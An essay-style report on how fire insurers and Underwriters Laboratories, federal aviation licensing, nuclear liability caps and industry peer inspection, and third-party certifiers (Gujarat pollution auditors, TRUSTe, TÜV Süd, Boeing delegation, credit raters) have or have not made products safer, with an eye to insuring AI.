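The pressure on manufacturers to go to UL came first from the price of insurance; no general law required it. Fire insurers increasingly priced a building feature by feature, so an owner could see what each improvement was worth. Zartman gives the example of a cotton mill with $200,000 of insurance. The machines that tore open the raw cotton often caught fire, and if they stood in the main building, the rate for the whole mill was $1.50 per $100, or $3,000 a year. If the owner moved them behind fire walls, into a section holding 15% of the value, the rate would stay at $1.50 for that section but drop to 50 cents for the rest, reducing the bill to $1,300.

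Sprinklers could also pay for themselves through lower premiums. Zartman's contributor says it was not uncommon to recover the cost in four or five years, though he worked for an insurer and was recommending them. To be sure of the lower rate, an owner needed a design that the insurers accepted. Testing a new sprinkler took about a year, and in 1909 only seven kinds were in common use. Insurers' approval kept bad sprinklers out of buildings but also made it very hard for a new company to enter the business.

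The National Board published a list of electrical fittings that met the National Electrical Code. *Optic Projection*, a manual for projector users, said readers could get the code and the list by post for five cents. An electrician who chose fittings from the list could expect less trouble from the insurer's inspector.

City governments gave the insurers' rules legal force. The National Board published a model building code in 1905, and Crawford and Goh report that many cities adopted it, in whole or with changes, and that electrical standards developed with UL also informed city and state codes. Once a city had written the insurers' rules into law, its inspectors could reject work that broke them, even in an uninsured building. Using listed fittings would have been the easy way to comply.

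The National Board put pressure on the cities too. After fire destroyed much of central Baltimore in 1904, the Board sent engineers to examine the water supplies and fire brigades of 55 large cities. Within eighteen months of the first report, 43 of the cities had spent a total of $5 million on their fire defences. Some would presumably have done so anyway after seeing what happened to Baltimore.

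Shops had an obvious reason to stock goods that would pass inspection, and UL's history mentions the label's sales value. It is less clear how many shops refused to sell unlabelled goods in these years.

### What a fire insurer had no reason to check

The fire insurer mostly had the same interests as everyone in the building. If a cable didn't overheat, the owner didn't lose the mill, the insurer didn't have to pay a claim, and nobody was burned. The arrangement worked in large part because of these shared interests, which depended on the insurer having promised to pay for the harm.

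The asbestos paper in Merrill's first report shows that fire testing could promote a material that was dangerous in other ways. According to UL's history, UL and the National Board helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos does resist fire, and the history credits it with saving many lives. But it also killed people who breathed it in while mining it, making products from it or removing it. Neither fire insurance nor fire tests covered lung disease.

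Even with fire, insurers could do little about property they didn't insure. Atkinson spent years warning Boston officials that many of the city's schools had only one folding iron ladder as a fire escape. Each public body told him that another was responsible. While writing his book, he sent someone to look again, and at one school the janitor couldn't open the rusted padlock that held the ladder shut.

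Testing individual products did not protect insurers from fires that spread through a city and struck thousands of customers at once. Atkinson's company would not insure city blocks, because a mill owner could protect his own mill but a shopkeeper in a crowded street depended on his neighbours. Other insurers did cover city blocks, and Crawford and Goh report that the San Francisco earthquake and fire of 1906 wiped out all the profit American fire insurers had made from underwriting since 1860.

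### Did the tests open the market for electricity?

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, call insurance the "quiet enabler" of major technologies and present UL as a precedent for AI. Trout and several of the other contributors work for insurers or brokers. Some evidence for their claim comes from the Edison Electric Light Co, which complained in its bulletin in January 1882 that fires from arc lamps had "somewhat prejudiced insurance people" and that "we must suffer in consequence".

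But the same bulletin reported new installations at a cotton mill, a wholesale grocer's and a German railway depot, so the insurers' doubts had evidently not stopped sales. The company also expected to win the insurers over by running its system safely, and did not mention needing an outside test.

The Chicago fair is the other main piece of evidence. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* says that the fair had no major electrical fire and helped show the world that alternating current was safe. Edison, who sold direct current, had argued that alternating current was dangerous. About 27 million people came, and seeing the lights may well have reassured them. If the insurers had refused cover, the fair might have used less electricity. Still, visitors saw a working system. UL did not yet exist, and there is no sign that many visitors knew who had inspected the system.

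The timing also counts against a large role for the laboratory. In 1896, the publisher of Pierce and Richardson's handbook to the insurers' electrical rules already described electricity as "coming into general use". UL had completed only 75 tests the year before and would not issue a label for another ten years.

Electricity had other advantages. Its main rival was gas, which the Edison Electric Light Co blamed for 78 deaths and 2,571 fires in its advertising in December 1882. A buyer who believed those figures could prefer electric light as safer than gas even if he still thought it dangerous. Over the following decades electricity also became much cheaper, and tungsten lamps gave far more light than carbon ones for the same power. In the early 1930s most American homes in towns had electricity, but only about one farm in ten did. Farmers could buy the same UL-labelled goods as anyone else,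 but they usually had no power line because running one to a few scattered customers cost too much.

Writers on fire insurance mostly stop short of claiming that UL created demand for electricity. UL's history cites the historian Scott Knowles on how important UL's expert panels were to preventing risk in America. Crawford and Goh argue that as cities became safer, insurers were willing to cover more property. They also attribute much of the 54% fall in American house fires between 1980 and 2023 to improvements that grew out of this early work. That claim is hard to judge because smoke alarms spread and smoking declined over the same period.

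If insurers opened a market for electric light anywhere, it was most likely in the New England mills. A mill owner who wanted to keep his cheap mutual insurance had to use lighting that the company accepted. Atkinson refused to cover mills lit by gasoline vapour and gave members little hope of cover if they used acetylene. He accepted electric light once his experts had written rules for it, and it replaced kerosene lamps in many of the mills. He doesn't say how many owners had been waiting for his permission. The rules came years before Merrill opened his laboratory.

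## Why did aviation and nuclear power turn to the state for assurance?

Fire insurers could make UL's approval valuable because so many building owners wanted fire insurance. Few aircraft owners had insurance of any kind, so when UL began certifying planes in the 1920s, it found almost no customers. Flying also needed lit routes and traffic rules, which insurers could not provide. In nuclear power, insurers were willing to inspect reactors but could cover only a tiny fraction of what a bad accident might cost.

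Federal licences for planes and pilots helped insurers return to aviation, though airmail contracts probably did more to build the airlines. A federal cap on nuclear liability removed an obstacle to building reactors, but did not by itself bring in many orders.

### A certificate that few owners wanted

In 1920 a group of aircraft insurers asked UL to help them decide which pilots and planes they could safely cover. They had been relying on a form that each pilot filled in about his own record, and many pilots added hours or left out crashes. From July 1921 the insurers agreed not to cover any plane against fire, theft or collision until UL had registered it.

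UL's own account, *Safety Takes Flight*, describes the checks. A pilot had to pass a medical examination, give his full flying history and name two people in the industry as references. A plane's owner could also apply for a certificate of airworthiness. An inspector examined the plane, filled in a 17-page report and, for his own safety, watched a test flight from the ground.

The United States had about 1,200 civil pilots in 1921. Over the next four years UL registered 47 pilots and 44 planes and issued 11 certificates of airworthiness, although it had hired 33 inspectors around the country.

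The insurers were losing interest by the time the scheme began. Sweeney (1928) reports in *Aircraft Insurance* that between 1919 and 1921 some paid out twice as much in claims as they took in premiums. Their association more or less disbanded. Only the Travelers Insurance Company continued through the lean years, and it sold just liability cover. An owner who could not get a policy had little reason to pay for a certificate that only insurers asked for.

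The Aero Club of America had tried licensing pilots even earlier, and by 1919 some 3,544 people held its certificates. Watner opposes government regulation on principle, but his *Chaos in the Air* quotes a historian who concedes that the club's scheme was weak. The club could punish a reckless pilot only by barring him from record attempts and official competitions, and most pilots took part in neither.

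### Why the industry asked for a law

President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926. According to the FAA (2012), industry leaders had urged him to because they thought aircraft could not reach their commercial potential without federal action. The FAA, which regulates American aviation today, descends from the office that the Act created, so it has some stake in this story, but other accounts agree with it. Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, lists the problems the young airlines faced: a sceptical public, inadequate aircraft, no liability insurance, and almost no airports or airways. A certificate might help with the public and the insurers, but it would not provide airports or airways.

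Many aviation leaders believed that people would not trust air travel without federal rules, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, said that aviation was the only industry that wanted the government to regulate it. Lee (1984), in *Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926*, calls this hyperbole but agrees that aviation's supporters wanted a federal law. But the trade magazine *Aviation* (1925) warned manufacturers and operators that strict regulation might hold commercial flying back.

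Fear didn't keep everyone from flying. Barnstormers toured the country in old army planes and sold rides of a minute or two for 50 cents or a dollar. One troupe, the Gates Flying Circus, claimed to have carried at least 750,000 passengers without seriously injuring any of them. Watner blames the 1926 Act for the barnstormers' disappearance, which larger companies may have welcomed. But people's willingness to take a joyride is weak evidence that they would have flown to a business meeting.

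The larger companies also had new income to protect. In 1925 Congress allowed the Post Office to hire private companies to carry airmail. Downs argues that this drew in big business and influential investors before certification began, and made some kind of federal regulation inevitable.

### What the government certified

The *Air Commerce Act of 1926* gave the U.S. secretary of commerce several jobs that UL could not have done alone. He had to rate aircraft for airworthiness, examine pilots, set traffic rules, investigate accidents, and publish their causes. He could also build lights and other navigation aids along the air routes, but not airports.

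The first regulations came out on December 31, 1926. Any plane in interstate or foreign commerce needed a licence, as did its pilot and the mechanics who repaired it. The fine for failing to apply was $500. A private pilot needed 10 hours of solo flying before taking the test, and a transport pilot needed 200. The department also began to approve designs, not just individual planes, and gave its first type certificate to a three-seat biplane in March 1927.

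The Act left gaps. Planes that stayed out of interstate commerce needed only an identification number, and Sweeney warned that a plane with an official-looking number might never have been inspected. The Act also let the secretary accept reports from the manufacturer's own qualified employees. A later version of this arrangement was used to certify the Boeing 737 MAX.

Much of the effort went into the routes. The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a biography of the first regulator, dates the department's first light beacon to December 1926, on the mail route between Chicago and Dallas. By January 1929 pilots could follow lights across the continent. The lights served everyone who flew, whether or not they paid, so it is hard to see how a testing laboratory could have charged for them.

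### How insurers and investors responded

Insurers began to return shortly before the government licensed anyone. A group from Philadelphia started covering damage to planes in 1926, and Sweeney had heard that it passed most of each risk on to Lloyd's of London. Two more groups entered in 1928, and premiums fell sharply. Insuring an airline for up to $10,000 per passenger and $100,000 per crash had cost about $3,000 a year, and competition sometimes cut that in half.

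The licences saved insurers some of the work they had once asked UL to do. Comstock (1933), in *Aviation Casualty Insurance*, prints a standard policy that did not pay if the plane was violating government regulations or the pilot had lost his licence, unless the parties agreed otherwise. Newer life insurance policies often excluded flying, but Sweeney thought the exclusion would not trouble a passenger who bought a ticket on a regular airline with licensed planes and pilots.

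But insurers treated even a transport pilot's licence as a minimum, since a pilot who flew well with one engine might be a poor risk with three. Some would trust a pilot in a three-engined Fokker but not in a three-engined Ford. Sweeney describes nearly all their rates as pure judgement.

Comstock's figures, which cover most of the American market, show how quickly the business grew:

| | Premiums | Claims paid, as a share of premiums |
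|---|---|---|
| **1926** | $30,000 | none |
| **1927** | $118,000 | 15% |
| **1928** | $498,000 | 29% |
| **1929** | $4.0 million | 35% |
| **1930** | $3.0 million | 81% |
| **1931** | $2.3 million | 74% |

The early figures understate claims as a share of premiums because lawsuits take years to settle. Even on these figures, insurers lost money covering crash damage to planes, with claims at 105% of premiums in 1930 and 133% in 1931. Brokers were playing the insurers off against each other, and in 1932 New York's insurance regulator had to ask the insurers to form a board, which set minimum rates.

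Competition may also have weakened insurers' inspections. Sweeney listed warning signs that insurers should watch for, such as careless maintenance and pressure on pilots to take chances, but admitted that they would sometimes have to ignore these signs to win a powerful broker's business. On small policies, the cost of inspecting would tempt them to insure many planes and hope for the best. Small boiler policies in Britain posed much the same problem.

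A decade after the Act, insurers were still losing money on airline passengers. *Aviation Insurance* (Woodward, 1938) puts passenger liability claims on scheduled airlines at 102% of premiums from 1932 to 1937, while insurers needed claims to be about 60% of premiums to cover their other costs. They were still raising their rates, and one of the three insurance groups had stopped covering airlines. In effect, insurers were subsidizing the airlines, which may have helped the airlines grow but is not assurance in the usual sense.

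Investors left less evidence about their motives. Sweeney mentioned a bull market in aviation shares in 1928 and thought much of it was sound, citing full order books and new mail contracts. He didn't suggest that investors were buying because the government had started to inspect planes.

### What filled the planes?

The number of passengers on American airlines more than doubled between 1932 and 1937, from 534,000 by Comstock's count to 1,267,580 by Woodward's. Deaths per mile did not fall over the same years, as we would expect them to have done if certification had won those passengers over by making flying safer. Time's *Safety Upstairs* (1940) lists the miles that passengers flew for each passenger killed: 22 million in 1933, 10 million in 1936 and 12 million in 1937. The figure returned to 22 million in 1938 and rose to 82 million in 1939.

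Certification could still have reassured people without changing the death rate, or kept the rate from rising. But comparing dates cannot separate the effects of the licences from those of other changes at the time. Lindbergh landed in Paris on May 21, 1927, three weeks after the deadline for applying for a licence, and a crowd of 300,000 welcomed him back to Washington. Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)* says his fame was unprecedented. New air-cooled engines were also coming into use, and insurers considered them a far better risk because they had less plumbing that could fail.

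The case for airmail is stronger, because a mail contract paid an airline whether or not the public was willing to fly. In August 1928 the Post Office cut its airmail rate to five cents an ounce, and so much mail arrived that nearly all the contractors stopped taking passengers to make room for it. Their business evidently did not depend on persuading nervous travellers to fly. Most of the major American airlines trace their origins to these mail contractors.

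There is also some evidence on how much a licence contributed to safety. In 1938 a year's accident insurance cost $1.80 per $1,000 for people who flew on scheduled airlines, and $15 to $35 for those who flew in other licensed aircraft. Some of that gap may reflect how often each group flew, but Time's *1.66% Safer* (1930) allows for distance and finds a similar gap. A person who flew 10,000 miles a year could expect to die in the 282nd year on scheduled flights and in the 36th on other flights. The airlines had more experienced pilots, better maintenance and lit routes. Both kinds of aircraft in the insurers' price list had a government licence, so the licence accounted for none of the difference between them.

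Airlines also cared about looking safe, which was sometimes different from being safe. Comstock wanted insurers to press the airlines to carry parachutes, which the army and navy had required since 1923. The airlines objected partly because they thought the sight of parachutes would scare off passengers. Sweeney guessed that if an airline handed parachutes to twelve passengers, six would decide not to fly.

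### Why nuclear power needed a limit on liability

The government was already certifying reactors when the insurance problem arose. From 1954, American utilities could own reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, but they had no way to survive being sued over a major accident. In 1957 the commission's WASH-740 report estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers formed pools so that no single company would bear a whole loss, but together they offered only $60 million per reactor, less than 1% of the estimated property damage.

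Utilities and the manufacturers of reactors and reactor parts had large, profitable businesses unrelated to reactors, and one accident could have wiped them out. A small company might have gone ahead anyway, since it could not lose more than it owned, but the utilities and manufacturers told Congress that they would not build without protection. They had an obvious reason to say so, since protection would save them money, but their fear was reasonable.

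Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The government promised to pay up to $500 million on top of the insurers' $60 million, and nobody would owe anything beyond the total. Later amendments replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry. The Act now has four main parts:

- **One source of payment.** If a supplier's faulty valve causes an accident, the reactor operator's cover still pays the victims. In a serious accident the operator also gives up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless.
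- **A private layer.** The operator buys about $500 million of liability insurance for each site from American Nuclear Insurers, the pools' successor.
- **An industry layer.** If the harm exceeds that, the operators of all the country's large reactors share the excess. The usual figure for this layer is about $13 billion, or roughly $137 million for each of some 95 reactors. (An inflation adjustment in 2023 raised the maximum by about 15%.)
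- **A limit.** Nobody owes anything above the two layers. Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims, but not to pay any particular sum.

Using the $13 billion figure, the bills for a moderate and a very large accident would look like this:

| Who pays | $1 billion accident | $50 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| **The site's insurer** | $500 million | $500 million |
| **All reactor operators** | $500 million | $13 billion |
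| **Nobody, unless Congress acts** | nothing | $36.5 billion |

In the first case each reactor's owner would owe about $5 million. In the second each would owe the full $137 million, in instalments over about seven years, and victims or taxpayers would bear almost three quarters of the harm. The operator that caused the accident would owe outsiders no more per reactor than operators elsewhere in the country. It would also lose its plant, but it would pay for about 0.3% of the harm to other people.

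Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, defends a cap of this kind and wants to copy it for AI. He argues that even without a cap, a company is liable in practice only for what it owns, so a cap well above that sum, combined with compulsory insurance, makes it liable for more. This argument works for a small company that owns a single reactor, but less well for an operator with tens of billions of dollars in assets, because the cap protects that operator's shareholders.

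The Act's liability cover seems to have been necessary for a market in private reactors, but not enough to create one. It probably made the first private reactors possible, but few utilities ordered one until the mid-1960s, when manufacturers began to offer whole plants at a fixed price. Orders dried up in the late 1970s as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed, even though the liability cap was still in place.

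### The operators start inspecting each other

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Very little radiation escaped. The insurers paid about $71 million in outsiders' claims and legal costs. Cleaning up the plant cost about $1 billion.

The accident barely harmed the neighbours, but it nearly ruined the owner and turned the public against every other operator's plants. This helps to explain why, before the end of the year, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another.

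INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Some team members work at other companies' plants, so they know the job and what a well-run plant looks like. The team rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but it has announced them at a yearly meeting of the companies' chief executives, so the executives learn in front of their peers how their plants compare.

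The ratings also affect insurance premiums. In 1980 utilities set up a mutual, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which insures them against damage to their own plants and the cost of lost power. Trout notes that NEIL requires its members to join INPO, and it considers INPO's ratings when setting their premiums. Claims from neighbours go mainly to a different insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, which employs its own engineers to inspect plants. Neighbours still benefit from NEIL's use of the ratings, because the failures that wreck a reactor could also release radiation.

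INPO can embarrass a company but has no power to close a plant. In the 1980s it repeatedly warned Philadelphia Electric about poor management at the Peach Bottom plant. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor licensing, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took the unusual step of sharing its ignored warnings with the company's board and the commission. Trout, relying on a book by Joseph Rees, credits this disclosure with bringing down the company's chief executive and chief operating officer.

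Still, the commission had to order the shutdown. Trout himself says self-regulation worked partly because of the constant threat of government action, along with peer pressure and the industry's shared dependence on public trust.

### Did the plants become safer?

American nuclear plants became more reliable. In 1980 a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year because something had gone wrong. By the mid-1990s this happened about once a year or less. Plants produced less than 60% of their potential output around 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. Fewer sudden shutdowns mean less strain on the equipment and fewer chances for operators to make a mistake, so the drop in shutdowns is probably some evidence that plants became safer too.

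It is harder to say how much of it INPO achieved. Trout reports that researchers have found the institute very effective, largely from the history of how it changed particular companies. But the commission also tightened its rules on training and control rooms after Three Mile Island, and plants earn more money when they run steadily. Every American operator joined INPO, so there are no similar plants outside it to compare.

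Inspections have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining still held in the cooling water. The corrosion had been growing for years, and neither INPO's visitors nor the commission's inspectors had caught it.

The record of serious accidents can't settle the question. American reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 without another core melting. If the true risk were one meltdown per 1,000 reactor-years, there would be only about a 1% chance of a record that clean, so we can be fairly confident the plants are safer than that. But the chance would be about 64% if the risk were one in 10,000, and 96% if it were one in 100,000. Nobody can tell from the record which of these two risks is closer to the truth, though one is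 ten times the other.

Early airlines had many accidents to study. *U.S. Air Line Accidents* (1933) counts 67 on scheduled services in the first half of 1932 alone, six of which killed passengers. When a Fokker airliner crashed in Kansas in 1931 and killed the football coach Knute Rockne, the government investigated under the 1926 Act, as Johnson describes. The investigators found that a wing had come off, and the Commerce Department temporarily grounded similar planes. The victims were paying passengers, and other people could choose not to fly, so an airline with a bad record could lose its customers within weeks.

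Most of a reactor's customers are in no more danger than anyone else, since their electricity may come from a plant a hundred miles away. The people at risk live near the plant, whoever supplies their power, and they can't make it safer by switching to another company. Insurers also can't wait for claims to learn which reactors are dangerous. They have to send engineers to inspect the reactors and estimate from the design how a failure might spread.

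## When does a certificate reassure buyers without making the product safer?

An insurer that inspects a reactor carelessly may have to pay for the accident. Most certifiers, by contrast, collect a fee from the company whose product they check, and if the product fails, someone else usually bears the loss. Their certificates can therefore reassure buyers without making the product safer, especially when the maker can choose a lenient certifier and nobody repeats the tests. A randomised experiment in India suggests that better rules can fix much of this problem, at least where a regulator has the power to impose them.

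### When a false certificate pays

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor. In bond markets this arrangement is called "issuer pays", because whoever issues the debt pays for its rating. Certifiers usually defend it by saying that they would be foolish to lie, since their reputation is all they have to sell. Whether that is true depends on how much they would gain by lying and how much business they would lose if caught.

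Suppose a certifier makes £10,000 a year in profit from each of its 20 clients. One client's product fails its test, and the client will go elsewhere unless the certifier passes the product anyway. A false pass keeps £10,000 of profit this year. If the truth comes out, the other 19 clients leave and the certifier loses £190,000 a year. At an interest rate of 10%, that lost income is worth £1.9 million today. The certifier therefore gains by lying if the chance of exposure this year is below about 0.5% (£10,000 divided by £1.9 million).

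If a weak boiler explodes once in 50 years, a certifier that lies about it has a 2% chance of being exposed each year, and honesty is more profitable. If a product fails only once in 1,000 years, lying is more profitable, because the certifier risks an average loss of £1,900 to keep £10,000. If one client brought in half of the certifier's profit, lying would be more profitable at any chance of exposure below 10% a year, even for the weak boiler.

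Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, studies the same trade-off in a more general model. He finds that honest certification requires high fees, and that it is easiest to sustain when one certifier has the whole market, because that certifier has the most to lose. Competition between certifiers, which we would normally expect to help customers, can make their certificates less reliable. Strausz also thinks that corrupt certification is fairly rare in practice. But his model assumes that one lie ruins the certifier and that buyers learn a product's true quality as soon as they use it, whereas the buyers of a weak dam may not discover the weakness for decades.

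The person who signs the certificate may also have different interests from the firm they work for. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, less than 1% of its worldwide revenue. By the arithmetic above, Andersen should have refused to approve Enron's misleading accounts. But Enron was a very important client for Andersen's Houston office, whose partners had much more to lose by refusing than the firm as a whole did. Andersen approved the accounts and collapsed after the scandal.

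### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor had to visit three times, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. The regulator could bar dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000.

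The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers picked about half at random and made four changes for them:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
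- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end, the researchers had the colleges repeat some of those plants' readings too, without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would presumably attract the least attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit, and the new system cut that to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting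 better auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL, the research network to which the four researchers belong, reports this as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The fall was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also had a large influence on the estimated effect, which dropped by almost half when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

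The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The improvement came from the worst polluters, which makes sense because the regulator was much harsher with them. It threatened to close plants, or cut off their electricity or water, in over 70% of its actions against plants more than ten times over the limit, compared with below 10% for plants just over it.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. It also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive. The regulator found the results persuasive and, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the study, approved random assignment,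 fixed fees and re-checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015.

### Seals for untrustworthy websites

The Gujarat audits were written for a regulator. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, charged the sites up to $7,999 a year for a seal aimed at ordinary customers.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared lists of certified sites with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each site a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware. (Edelman sat on its advisory board.) The comparison covered about half a million of the web's most popular sites and used certification lists from around January 2006.

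| | Sites | Untrustworthy, by SiteAdvisor's tests |
|---|---|---|
| **TRUSTe seal** | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| **No TRUSTe seal** | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| **BBBOnLine privacy seal** | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

TRUSTe-certified sites still did worse than uncertified ones after Edelman allowed for popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads. Sites with something to hide had more reason to buy a seal, and TRUSTe relied heavily on what applicants said about themselves, so the seal probably attracted worse sites rather than making sites worse. A test address given to Maxmoolah, a certified site, received 485 emails a week. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

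TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion and said that 12% of applicants did not earn its seal. It also reasonably pointed out that its rules covered privacy and did not limit how many emails a site could send, so a site could follow the rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman replied that customers treat such seals as a sign of good behaviour generally.

TRUSTe's later record is harder to defend. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised (FTC, 2015). TRUSTe paid $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing (*Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, Los Angeles Times, 2014).

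BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, and its sites did better, although with only three failures the difference could be luck. Websites evidently preferred the seal that was easier to get. BBBOnLine had few members and a backlog of applications, and it eventually closed its privacy seal to new applicants.

### What the certifiers knew

The mining company Vale needed a declaration that a dam holding back mining waste near Brumadinho, Brazil, was stable. Vale's *Clarifications on the Dam I of the Córrego do Feijão Mine* records that TÜV Süd's Brazilian branch issued two declarations, in June and September 2018. The dam collapsed on January 25, 2019, and the mud killed 270 people.

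In its own audit, TÜV Süd had calculated a safety factor of 1.09 for one kind of failure, meaning that the dam was only about 9% stronger than it needed to be to stay up. World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019) adds that even this figure depended on unreliable water pressure measurements. *Brazil dam* (Hill, 2019) reports that emails seized by investigators show that the company's analyses fell short of the official level for certification. In May 2018 a TÜV Süd expert had warned at least three colleagues and a Vale representative that the dam was unstable, according to press reports collected in Public Eye's *When commodity traders get caught*. Brazilian prosecutors suspect that Vale pressured the inspectors.

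TÜV Süd has responded that its declaration described the dam's condition at the time and came with a very comprehensive report. A Reuters review in Insurance Journal (2019) found that the report raised concerns about drainage and monitoring, but TÜV Süd still concluded that the dam met the legal minimum.

The FAA had long let Boeing employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, and it did so for the 737 MAX. The new plane had software called MCAS that could push its nose down based on readings from a single sensor. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator in 2012, and that the pilot considered the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. The FAA certified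 the plane in 2017, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

Still, delegation doesn't always fail. American passenger airlines flew many planes approved this way, and between February 2009 and January 2025 no airline had a crash that killed more than one person. The FAA also made a serious mistake of its own after the first MAX crash. It estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

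Credit ratings show what can happen when a few clients bring a certifier a lot of business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate them. Investors could hardly examine every loan, so they relied on the rating. Some analysts had doubts at the time, and in 2007 one at Standard & Poor's wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The official American inquiry into the crisis found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating, AAA, to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. Moody's later downgraded 83% of that year's AAA mortgage securities.

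*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) finds in a formal model that reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Once those ratings become a major source of income, an agency with a good enough reputation always inflates them. Duflo and colleagues cite some direct evidence from Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

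Fees don't explain all the bad ratings. The agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once, and an agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake. But the punishment for failure was milder than in the worked example. Moody's shares fell 15% in a day in May 2008 after it said it was investigating errors in its ratings, yet the same three agencies still dominate the market.

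### What better rules could fix

These failures are a good argument against letting companies choose their own checkers, but a weaker one against certification in general. Each of the Gujarat reforms addresses a particular fault.

Random assignment stops companies from shopping for a lenient certifier. It needs a reasonable number of competent certifiers, and Gujarat had around 40 audit firms. It is harder in a field with only three rating agencies, or where a certifier needs a year to understand the client. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. Someone must also be able to compel companies to take part, since a company that benefits from choosing its certifier won't volunteer.

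When certifiers are paid from a common pool, their fee doesn't depend on their verdict and can be set high enough to cover the work. Mathis and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for credit ratings, with a central platform paying the agency. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to structured-debt deals, but the final law required regulators to study the idea first, and they never adopted it. Underwriters Laboratories charged manufacturers whether or not their products passed, which helps, but a manufacturer with a choice of laboratories could still go elsewhere the next year.

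Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue in *Certification and Market Transparency* that buyers would often learn less if they paid for certification instead of sellers. When sellers pay, buyers can treat a missing certificate as a warning. When buyers pay, the certifier earns more if they remain unsure about quality, so it has a reason to keep them unsure. The model assumes an honest certifier, so it doesn't address false passes, but it does suggest that sellers should keep paying while someone else controls the money.

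Re-checks are especially useful for rare disasters. In the worked example, the certifier had only a 0.1% chance a year of being exposed for lying about the product that fails once in 1,000 years, so it lied. If someone re-checked one certificate in 50 each year and reliably caught false passes, that chance would rise to about 2%, and lying would no longer be profitable. The re-checker also has to test what customers get. Stahl and Strausz mention that Stiftung Warentest, a German consumer testing body, ordered its samples from manufacturers until it caught one manipulating them, and then began buying from shops.

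Edelman suggests making careless website certifiers liable for their errors, noting that TRUSTe's terms told users not to rely on its certificates. But liability works less well when the harm is rare and very large. To deter the lie about the 1,000-year product, a court would have to make the certifier pay about £8 million in damages on top of its lost business. The firm is worth only £2 million, so it could not pay the damages unless it also had to carry insurance.

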